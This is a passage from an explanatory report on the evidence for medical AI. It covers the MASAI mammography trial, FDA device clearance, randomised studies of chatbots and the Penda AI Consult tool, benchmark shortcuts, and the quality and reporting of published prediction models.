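Good data were not enough, however. The contest entries that did worse than radiologists were tested on 68,008 consecutive women from the same national programme. They were tested as replacements for a radiologist, while MASAI used AI to decide where a second radiologist was needed. In that role, AI could be useful without being better than a radiologist. The software had also improved by the time of MASAI, so the change of role may not explain the whole difference in results.

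AI also fit naturally into the screening routine. Radiologists already read every mammogram on a screen after the woman had gone home, and clinics had an established procedure for following up anything suspicious. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that adopting the method mostly requires connecting the software to existing IT systems. Staff in the Thai eye clinics, by contrast, had to take usable photographs and get a result while patients waited.

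The remaining requirement was money for a very large study, because interval cancers affect fewer than two in 1,000 screened women. A trial of 500 women would produce about one case. Even a trial of 10,000 would produce only about nine in the standard group, and chance would typically move that number up or down by three. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government paid for MASAI, and the final report came out more than three years after the last woman joined.

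One success cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, but Germany is a useful comparison. It also had a national programme, standard records and a place for AI in the screening routine, but its study was much less convincing because it did not randomise the women. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by January 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Many countries have screening programmes, so the rarest condition seems to have been a team with the funding and willingness to run a trial.

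### Whether weak papers delayed the result

Freeman and colleagues had to discard more than 99% of the records they found, and they remark that the large volume of development studies did not reflect products ready for screening. This matches the low-barrier explanation, in which papers are numerous because weak models are easy to produce and publish. The UK committee needed a systematic review to learn that the evidence was inadequate.

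There is little sign that the publication of weak papers delayed MASAI. The trial had been enrolling women for almost five months when the review appeared, and the review lists a randomised trial of the same design as already under way. Lång's team had tested a commercial product on Swedish mammograms themselves, so they did not have to search thousands of papers for a promising model. Most of the time after that went on enrolling women and waiting to see who developed cancer, and better journals could not have shortened either step.

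Weak papers could have caused delay earlier or elsewhere. Their exaggerated claims may have made health authorities sceptical, or convinced funders that the question was settled and no trial was needed. But they may also have attracted money to the field. Nobody has measured any of these effects. At most, the ease of producing and publishing weak models could explain why this trial didn't start sooner.

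### How few US devices have such evidence

Few other medical AI products have evidence this good. Some have been tested in randomised trials, such as AI that points out growths during a colonoscopy, but most reach the market without one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, although its own table classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve of the trials had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the trials had as their main outcome something that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

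Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and about three-quarters of the trials had 500 participants or fewer.

These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summary of each device, and they acknowledge that they could have missed unregistered or unpublished studies. They could also have missed university trials that began after the FDA cleared a product. Transpara is authorised in the United States, so MASAI itself is the sort of trial they might have missed. In the review of radiology devices mentioned earlier, 5% of devices had any prospective testing reported in their FDA documents. The strict definition of a patient outcome may also have lowered the count, since interval cancers might not have met it. But even if there were several times as many trials,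 the great majority of devices would still not have one.

The main reason is how the FDA authorises them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) route, as did Bayesian Health's sepsis tool. On this route, a company compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate. Suppose the FDA clears a program that marks suspicious spots on scans, based on a test with stored images. A second company can then show that its program works about as well, and a third can compare its own with the second. All three programs may be accurate, but none of the companies has had to find out whether patients do better. Six of the 691 devices had a reported randomised trial.

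Some companies do even less testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of the devices in that field had no clinical testing and were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate device. The FDA has stricter routes for new kinds of device and for the riskiest ones, but few AI products have gone through them.

There is a reasonable case for the easier route. A program that measures bone angles may need only a check that its measurements are right. Trials also take longer than the time between software updates. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models inside it three times. If every update needed a trial like MASAI, hospitals would always be using old versions. Regulators could instead require one good trial of a way of using AI, then compare each new version with the tested one on stored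 images.

Under present rules a company has little reason to pay for even the first trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that US insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, and that investors value a start-up more for its clearance than for its effect on patients. A trial would take years and could end with a result that hurts sales.

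## Chatbots that give medical advice

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to what users type. They can provide a great deal of medical information, and people can find them without searching through thousands of papers. If medical AI went unused mainly because most models were badly trained, or because good models were hard to find among weak ones, chatbots should be widely used. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, though it is less clear that the people asking are better off.

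### People with a chatbot and people without one

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine.

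The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the group without them. They were worse at naming the condition than people who used search engines, who did so more than 40% of the time.

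Most of the loss of accuracy in naming conditions therefore occurred in the conversation between the person and the model. In choosing an action, however, the models were right only slightly more than half the time even when given the whole scenario, so a perfect conversation would still have left many people with the wrong advice. The participants were also acting out a description, whereas real patients can feel their own symptoms and answer questions that a script does not cover, though they may also be frightened or confused.

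Bean and colleagues found that people often did not know which details the model needed. The models mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small changes in wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is a clue to this kind of bleed, so the model had some reason to treat the messages differently. A doctor who heard only the second description would have asked how quickly the headache came on.

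### Whether newer models ask first

The three models were state of the art in late 2024 and are now well out of date. Newer ones could close much of the gap by asking better questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested this in July 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and become more worrying. One patient suspects food poisoning but turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal.

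In 9 of 12 conversations, the model offered advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, this happened in none of the 12. The instruction had less effect on what the models asked. In the food poisoning case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction. This was a small demonstration, with each case run once per model and no real patients.

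A larger test, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), made 32 models request clinical facts one at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the worst scored 40.2%. Newer models tended to do better, so the weakness that Bean and colleagues saw has probably shrunk somewhat.

The person using the model matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know better than most people which details to mention and which answers to believe. The comparison with Bean's participants is loose, however, because the cases were different and the rheumatic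 diseases were hard enough that a model could help a lot. For one disease, no student in the control group got the diagnosis right.

Hua and colleagues changed chatbots' behaviour considerably with a few sentences of instructions and no new training data, which suggests that some of the fault lies in how companies set the models up. The training data may also be part of the problem. Textbooks and exam papers describe illnesses clearly, and there are far fewer public records of worried people describing their symptoms badly, so chatbots may have learned from vast amounts of the wrong text.

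### AI Consult in Nairobi

GPT-4o, one of the three models in Bean's study, did better when it advised clinicians instead of patients. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice, and red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge. Patients never use the model themselves, so they do not need to know what to tell it.

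*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool, AI Consult, to half of its clinicians. Doctors graded the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

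Getting clinicians to use AI Consult took a lot of work. An early version ran only when they clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background, then found that it gave too many red warnings and recommended tests the clinics did not have. Advice could also arrive after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians had to start writing their notes during the visit instead of after the patient had left.

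In the first month, clinicians still left many red warnings unresolved, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians whose notes the tool checked without showing them the warnings. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, so a better model cannot explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since clinicians would probably have got used to the tool even without coaching.

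There are reasons to be cautious about the fall in errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors graded written notes, and a tool that checks notes may improve the writing more than the care. Two doctors grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

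In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult affected patients' outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. They counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

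The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Neither figure establishes a benefit or a harm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in failures, which is the adjusted figure.

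The trial confirmed that the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to find both the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, and more coaching might have increased its effect.

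Even perfect uptake might not have produced a clear result. Treatment failed for only one patient in 50 without the tool, partly because many illnesses seen in primary care get better anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the US radio network NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. AI Consult cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so a clinic might reasonably use it without waiting for such a trial. The saving does not account for the cost of building the tool or coaching the staff.

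### Exam questions with the pictures removed

Trials like this are rare compared with tests on written questions. In late 2024, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues found 27 clinical trials of language models, only five of which had published results (*Large language models in medicine*, 2024). Hua and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Bedi and colleagues among other work, note that much of the evidence comes from exam-style tasks, simulations and cases written by clinicians. Studies of real patients' words or records are less common. Exam questions are convenient because they have agreed answers and a computer can mark them.

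A good mark does not show how a model reached its answers. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that come with medical images, then took the images away. One set of questions takes its name from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Three of the strongest models scored as follows:

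| Model | NEJM questions, with images | NEJM questions, without images | 175 questions that need the image, with it | The same 175, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 68% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 65% | 67% | 37% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 67% | 62% | 38% |

The scores on the full set are not very suspicious in themselves, because the text of a question often describes the patient, and a good doctor could guess many of the answers from it. The results on the 175 questions are more suspicious, because random guessing would score 20%.

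When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. The models might have seen some of the questions during training, since many are online, but if GPT-5 had memorized the right answers, it should still have picked them. It seems more likely that it had been using clues in how the options fitted together, a shortcut much like relying on hospital markers in chest X-rays.

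GPT-5 did also use the images. With the images present and the wrong options irrelevant, its score on the 175 questions rose to 91%. In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that part of that fall may be because some of the new images were harder to read. Still, a hospital could not tell from the original 81% how much of the score came from reading images.

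The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it often refused to answer. In a clinic, refusing to interpret a missing scan would be correct, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

Text-only tests also find weaknesses. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases in a test involving contradictions, while three other models stayed correct in those five. All four models remained equally good at recognising urgent problems.

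### Studies that need only prompts

In 2020, a team that wanted to publish on COVID-19 had to at least gather some images and train a network. A study of a chatbot requires no training. A researcher can write a few cases or download exam questions, send them to several models and tabulate the answers, and AI can help write the paper. This makes weak papers even easier to produce, but they are now weak evaluations of good models. Such a study can go wrong even when the model is not at fault, because the score depends on how the researcher asks the questions and marks the answers.

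One example is the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or sex, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, typically advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

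That figure comes from 64 replies to just four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Testing 16 versions of each case makes the result for that case more precise but provides little information about other emergencies. In an additional test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 replies.

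*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the 60 cases. The original prompts required a single letter from A to D and did not allow the model to ask questions. With those prompts, the models underestimated urgency in 17% of replies to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models got the same messages but had to answer with a letter. In every free-text reply counted as an error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as the 24-to-48-hour option.

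The format affected scores across all 60 cases too. GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer 74% of the time in free text and 87% when it had to answer the same messages by choosing a letter. Two teams could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model on the same cases without either miscalculating. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got opposite results on two sets of cases. Patient-style messages with free-text answers raised accuracy by about six percentage points over the exam format in their first experiment, on 17 cases of their own, but lowered it by three on the 60 original cases.

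The original study still has value. Three doctors had independently used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The original study also found, in a result unrelated to the choice of letters, that a banner offering crisis help appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts and was less reliable when the patient had mentioned a method.

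When evaluations are easy to run, it is also easier to check other people's work. The first version of the reply appeared the month after the original study, whereas Epic's sepsis model had been in hospitals for three years before a large independent test came out. Weak evaluations do not explain Bean's results, because the participants were given a capable model and did not have to choose one from the literature. Such evaluations are more likely to mislead a hospital that compares products by their exam scores, or a regulator who sees a single alarming percentage.

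### Image models pretrained on large collections

Developers have tried to repeat the success of language models with medical images. They pretrain one large model, often called a foundation model, on a big, varied collection of images, so that others can adapt it to many tasks with few labelled examples. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of such models, includes MedSAM as an example. MedSAM outlines structures in images and learned from more than a million labelled images, including CT scans, X-rays and ultrasound.

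Pretrained imaging models have some of the same problems. According to Muneer and colleagues, they adapt impressively to new tasks, but their accuracy at classifying disease often falls considerably on images from outside sources. They also lack prospective tests of whether they help patients. Networks trained with full labels for one task still outline structures more accurately than pretrained models in breast ultrasound and brain MRI. Some pretrained models do perform well on outside data, including MedSegX, which was trained on images of 39 organs and also did well on groups of patients it had not seen before.

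A shortage of data is still a better explanation for models that read medical scans than for chatbots. Language models could learn from much of the public internet, but privacy rules limit access to scans, and there are few examples of rare diseases however many hospitals take part. Muneer and colleagues name the scarcity of representative data as one of the main obstacles. More varied scans might therefore still improve these models a good deal, whereas GPT-4o could already name the condition in most of Bean's scenarios.

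## How reviewers and clinicians judge published models

Bean and colleagues gave their participants a capable chatbot, but a hospital looking for a prediction model in medical journals has to choose one itself, usually from the papers alone. According to the low-barrier explanation, weak models make sound ones hard to find. That can only be true if reviewers and clinicians have trouble telling them apart.

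### What papers leave out

To trust a model, a reader needs to know which patients' data it was built on and how the team decided who had the disease. If the people making the diagnosis had already seen the predictors, the model may partly be predicting their opinion. The reader also needs to know how many patients had the disease, how the team handled missing data, and how well the model did on new patients, including its calibration. Unless the paper provides the model, as a formula or a program, nobody else can test it.

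Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, checked how often papers give such information. They took a random tenth of the articles their search found for 2018 and 2019 and selected 152 that used machine learning to build a model, excluding those about models that read images. They rated each paper's recommended model with PROBAST, a standard set of questions about risk of bias. The table shows seven of the questions.

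| Question | Yes or probably | No or probably not | Paper gives too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the data come from a suitable source? | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Did the team determine the outcome without knowing the predictors? | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Did enough patients have the outcome? | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Did the analysis include everyone enrolled? | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Did the team handle missing data properly? | 13% | 41% | 46% |
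| Did it measure performance properly? | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Did it allow for overfitting? | 50% | 39% | 11% |

The reviewers judged a sample too small if it had fewer than ten patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor. A team considering 20 predictors therefore needed at least 200 patients with the outcome.

Of the 152 models, 133 (88%) had a high risk of bias. The analysis was at high risk of bias in 84% of models, and the choice of patients and data source in only 24%. This gap is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it seems, because the rating of the analysis includes sample size, and more than half the teams had too few patients. Still, about two in five teams mishandled missing data and about as many failed to deal with overfitting, though they could have done better on both with the patients they had.

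Even external validation does not guarantee quality. Nineteen of the studies included an external validation, and the reviewers rated 15 of these at high risk of bias. Twelve of the 19 papers gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell whether the researchers had chosen suitable patients.

Most papers include no external validation, and the share that do is similar across quite different groups of papers. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* covers 579 models built from electronic health records between 2009 and 2019, and about 10% of them were externally validated in the same paper. External validation appeared in 14% of the 535 papers covered by *Radiology artificial intelligence* and 16% of the 119 papers from July 2020 covered by *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*.

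Papers report calibration even less often. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) found no measure of it for 494 of 522 machine-learning models. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), the same team concluded that papers rarely report the information a reader needs to decide whether to use a model. A poorly reported model may still be good, but readers can't tell from the paper.

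### What papers claim

Authors often report favourable results for AI from studies with a high risk of bias. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. Only nine were prospective, and 58 had a high risk of bias. Yet 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least as good as the clinicians, including 23 that described it as better. None of those 23 mentioned that the AI still needed prospective trials.

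The typical study compared its algorithm with only four experts, and about 44% of the cases in its test set had the disease. Suppose an algorithm detects 90% of disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. In a test set like that, 88% of the people it flags will have the disease, but in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, only 8% of those flagged will. A doctor who reads only the abstract could easily expect 88%.

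One algorithm in the review, for diagnosing cataracts in children, later went through a randomised trial with 350 patients. Its diagnostic accuracy fell from 98% in the earlier non-randomised study to 87% in the trial, where senior consultants scored 99%. Its accuracy at recommending treatment fell from 93% to 71%, compared with 97% for the consultants. A clinic relying on the first study would have expected the algorithm to be nearly as accurate as a consultant, though it was faster than the consultants and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. AI did better in another randomised trial in the review, where doctors found adenomas in 29% of colonoscopy patients with its help and 20% without it.

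Overstated conclusions are also common outside imaging. Of the 152 machine-learning studies, 21 recommended the model for daily practice in the abstract, and 20 of those models had no external validation. In the main text, 74 studies recommended clinical use of a model that had not been externally validated. Even external validation often doesn't show whether a model improves care. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, covers 56 studies with external validation. To judge clinical usefulness, 40 compared the model with clinicians, 15 compared it with established clinical tools, and one did both, but a model can do well in such comparisons without improving care.

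### Too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Doctors comparing models often look first at the AUC. Many papers label it with terms such as "acceptable" above 0.7, "excellent" above 0.8 and "outstanding" above 0.9. These labels vary between papers and have no scientific basis. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) suspected that researchers treat the thresholds as targets. For *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, they extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of 96,986 medical papers and counted how often each value occurred.

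If researchers reported whatever they found, the number of results at each AUC value should change smoothly, because nothing about disease makes an AUC of 0.81 much more likely than 0.79. Instead, there were more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. The excess totalled thousands of values. Rounding up does not explain it, because the researchers who analysed the values left out those with one decimal place and counted 0.80 as below the threshold.

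A team can get a model's score over a threshold in many ways, such as trying several random splits of the data and reporting the best, dropping patients who are hard to classify, or including a blood test taken after the diagnosis. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.78, and a team tests it on 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. It has about a 27% chance of scoring above 0.80. If the team tests it on five separate groups of this size and reports only the best result, the probability rises to 79%. Splits of a single dataset would raise it less, because they share patients.

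The pattern could also arise without anyone reanalysing data if journals reject papers on models with an AUC of 0.79. White and colleagues therefore looked at *PLOS One*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar pattern. They take this as some evidence that authors, rather than journals, cause the pattern. But authors might do so without reanalysing data, by abandoning models that score 0.79 and writing up only those that do better. Each published AUC would be honestly obtained, but the published values would be too high on average.

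The excess therefore shows that people select results, but not how they do it or whether a particular AUC of 0.81 is genuine. Moving a score from 0.79 to 0.81 makes little difference to patients in itself, but some of the methods used to raise it do much more damage. For example, a model that relies on a test taken after the diagnosis could have a very high AUC and still be useless to a doctor who hasn't made the diagnosis yet.

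### Why most models that pass a check can be unsound

The number of weak models matters because every check lets some of them through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published models are sound, and someone at a hospital who reads the papers passes 90% of the sound models and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 45 sound models and 285 unsound ones pass, so about 14% of those that pass are sound. These figures are invented, but the 5% of models assumed to be sound is about the share of COVID-19 prognostic results that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias.

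The calculation is the same as for a medical test, and is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is sound = (sound models ÷ unsound models) × (share of sound models passed ÷ share of unsound models passed).

Here the odds that a model the hospital passes is sound are (50 ÷ 950) × (0.9 ÷ 0.3), or 3 to 19, which means about 14% of the models it passes are sound. If researchers publish another 950 unsound models, the odds halve. The hospital then passes 615 models, of which 45, or about 7%, are sound. If researchers instead doubled the number of sound models, perhaps with better data, the share would rise from 14% to 24%.

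The hospital could also improve its check. For half of the models that pass to be sound, the check would have to let through only about 5% of the unsound ones in the original 1,000, or about 2% after the flood. If a very strict check passed 1% of unsound models and 20% of sound ones, about half of those that passed would be sound, but the hospital would have discarded 40 of the 50 sound models. Similarly, requiring external validation would exclude most of the Alzheimer's studies with a low risk of leakage.

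Another way is to check repeatedly, but real checks are not independent. If a paper does not mention that the team dropped half its patients, three readers will all miss it. If three checks were independent and each passed 90% of sound and 30% of unsound models, 59% of the models that passed all three would be sound. With the extra 950 unsound models, it would take a fourth check to get above half. Doubling the number of weak models would then add about one more round of checking for the hospital, which would be manageable.

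The real numbers are larger, though they cover all of medicine. Arshi and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 articles a year present new regression models, not counting other types of model, and that about 36,000 articles between 1995 and 2020 tested a model on other patients, roughly one for every four that introduced a model. A single article can contain many models, and the 152 machine-learning studies developed 1,429 between them. White and colleagues' much higher figure of 4,200 publications a week related to prediction modelling includes everything that a broad search picks up. In Arshi and colleagues' broad search, only about 2% of the articles presented a new model.

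### Whether checklists improved reporting

Researchers have tried to make papers easier to judge by listing what authors should report. The 2015 TRIPOD checklist did this for prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with 27 items that also cover machine learning, partly because off-the-shelf software has made models faster and easier to develop. The items include where the data came from, how the team chose its sample size, and how others can run the model.

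Better reporting doesn't improve the study itself. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and a team can satisfy an item by admitting a mistake, though the admission still helps readers. In the calculation above, a hospital that could see which teams had mishandled missing data would approve fewer unsound models, even if no team changed its methods.

There is little sign that the 2015 checklist had much effect. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* describes limited improvement between 2009 and 2019. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* covered 121 papers, nearly two-thirds of them published after 2015, and found that the typical paper reported only 46% of the items that applied to it. Nagendran and colleagues, who used a shortened list, found a median of 62% for imaging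 studies.

Adherence to specialist checklists has been no better. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* checks 27 papers on papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve, against CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. The introduction was the only section in which most papers met more than half of the criteria. Adherence was worst in the results sections, and most papers omitted clinical and demographic information about the patients.

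One reason may be that authors don't use the checklists. Only 13 of the 152 machine-learning studies cited a reporting guideline. The two randomised trials in Nagendran and colleagues' review reported 84% and 81% of the items on the checklist for trials, so authors can evidently report most items, though these are only two papers. Without TRIPOD, reporting might also have become worse as newcomers entered the field, and before-and-after comparisons cannot rule that out. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score papers against the new checklist, which should make the checklist's effect easier to measure.

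### How well experts can rate a model

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion to the reporting checklist and a tool for judging quality. It updates PROBAST with 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how the team tested it. It is meant for companies, journal editors and health policy organisations as well as researchers writing reviews.

Reviewers' answers to PROBAST's questions depend on what a paper reports, and the more detailed the questions are, the more often the paper lacks the information to answer them. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a January 2026 review about a dangerous pregnancy complication, used the older version of PROBAST so that its results could be compared with those of earlier reviews. Its reviewers also expected a full assessment with the new version to be "dominated by underreporting rather than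 demonstrated bias".

The ratings also do little to distinguish models when almost all of them are bad. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, from 2025, rates nine of 15 studies at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk. In *Risk prediction models for postoperative atrial fibrillation in patients with lung cancer*, from June 2026, every study is at high risk. A hospital that needs a model for these patients learns to distrust all the reported scores, but not which model to test first. The ratings can also put people off a useful model. The 4C Mortality Score for COVID-19 was not on Wynants and colleagues' list of low-risk models, yet it did best in the 18-country test.

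Experts using PROBAST do not always agree. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, which draws on 139 reviews, reports low agreement between raters. It also reports that the risk of bias in prediction studies has stayed fairly stable over the years, despite influential papers on how to improve them. Kaul later found better agreement across more than 2,150 assessments. This may be because the raters had planned how to answer difficult questions and met to settle their differences, which few hospital committees could do for every model they consider.

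AI may reduce the work needed for such assessments. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media*, a review from November 2026, used ChatGPT to help find the relevant passages in each paper and suggest preliminary PROBAST+AI ratings. Two researchers then checked every rating, and people made the final judgements. If this proves reliable, checking papers could become faster, as writing them already has, but neither people nor AI can recover information missing from a paper.

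### What peer reviewers miss

Authors, peer reviewers and editors sometimes all miss errors that can be found without special tools. While reading abstracts for their study, White and colleagues found a confidence interval for the AUC that ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value, and others with upper limits above 1, which is impossible. One abstract presented 0.5, the score for guessing, as its "highest" AUC. Another described an AUC below 0.75 as "excellent". White and colleagues did not count such errors systematically, so these examples don't show how often obvious mistakes get published.

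The high share of biased studies in journals does not prove that peer review is useless, because the reviews that measured it cover only published papers. Suppose 95% of submitted papers have a high risk of bias, compared with 88% of published ones. Peer reviewers would then be about two and a half times as likely to accept a paper without a high risk of bias as one with it. This filter would be a little weaker than the hypothetical check that left a hospital with 14% sound models, and a rejected paper may well appear in another journal.

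None of these reviews tested clinicians directly. A good test would give doctors an unlabeled mix of sound and flawed papers and count how many of each kind describe a model they would be willing to use. Most doctors would probably do worse than trained PROBAST raters, since they have less time and statistical training. But they may notice problems that a statistician would miss, such as a predictor that is never available when they have to make the decision.

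### Statisticians, shared code and local tests

A statistical reviewer is more likely than other reviewers to notice overfitting or a badly chosen performance measure. The BMJ's *Decision on Manuscript ID BMJ-2019-052733.R1* (2019), a letter about a review article by Nagendran and colleagues, shows how thorough peer review can be. Seven reviewers had commented on the manuscript, and a statistical consultant then raised further concerns about the revised version. Giving the same attention to 10,000 new regression papers a year would take 80,000 reviews, 10,000 of them by statisticians.

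Involving a statistician before the analysis would be more efficient, but about 80% of the obstetric papers had no epidemiologist or statistician on the team. Even when a team includes one, colleagues may not want the advice. White and colleagues cite a survey in which 22% of US statisticians reported being asked in the previous five years to remove or alter data to better support a hypothesis. White and colleagues recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results, so the authors gain nothing by pushing an AUC past 0.8. Few researchers use this format so far.

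Sharing the analysis code lets others look for mistakes, such as adding artificial patients before setting the test set aside, and sharing the code for the finished model lets a hospital try it. Privacy rules often prevent teams from sharing patient data but are less of an obstacle to sharing code. Yet of Nagendran and colleagues' 81 studies, six made their code available, four their data, and one both. TRIPOD+AI may not change this much, because it only requires authors to state whether their code is available. Someone also has to read the code, which Kapoor and Narayanan say peer reviewers rarely do.

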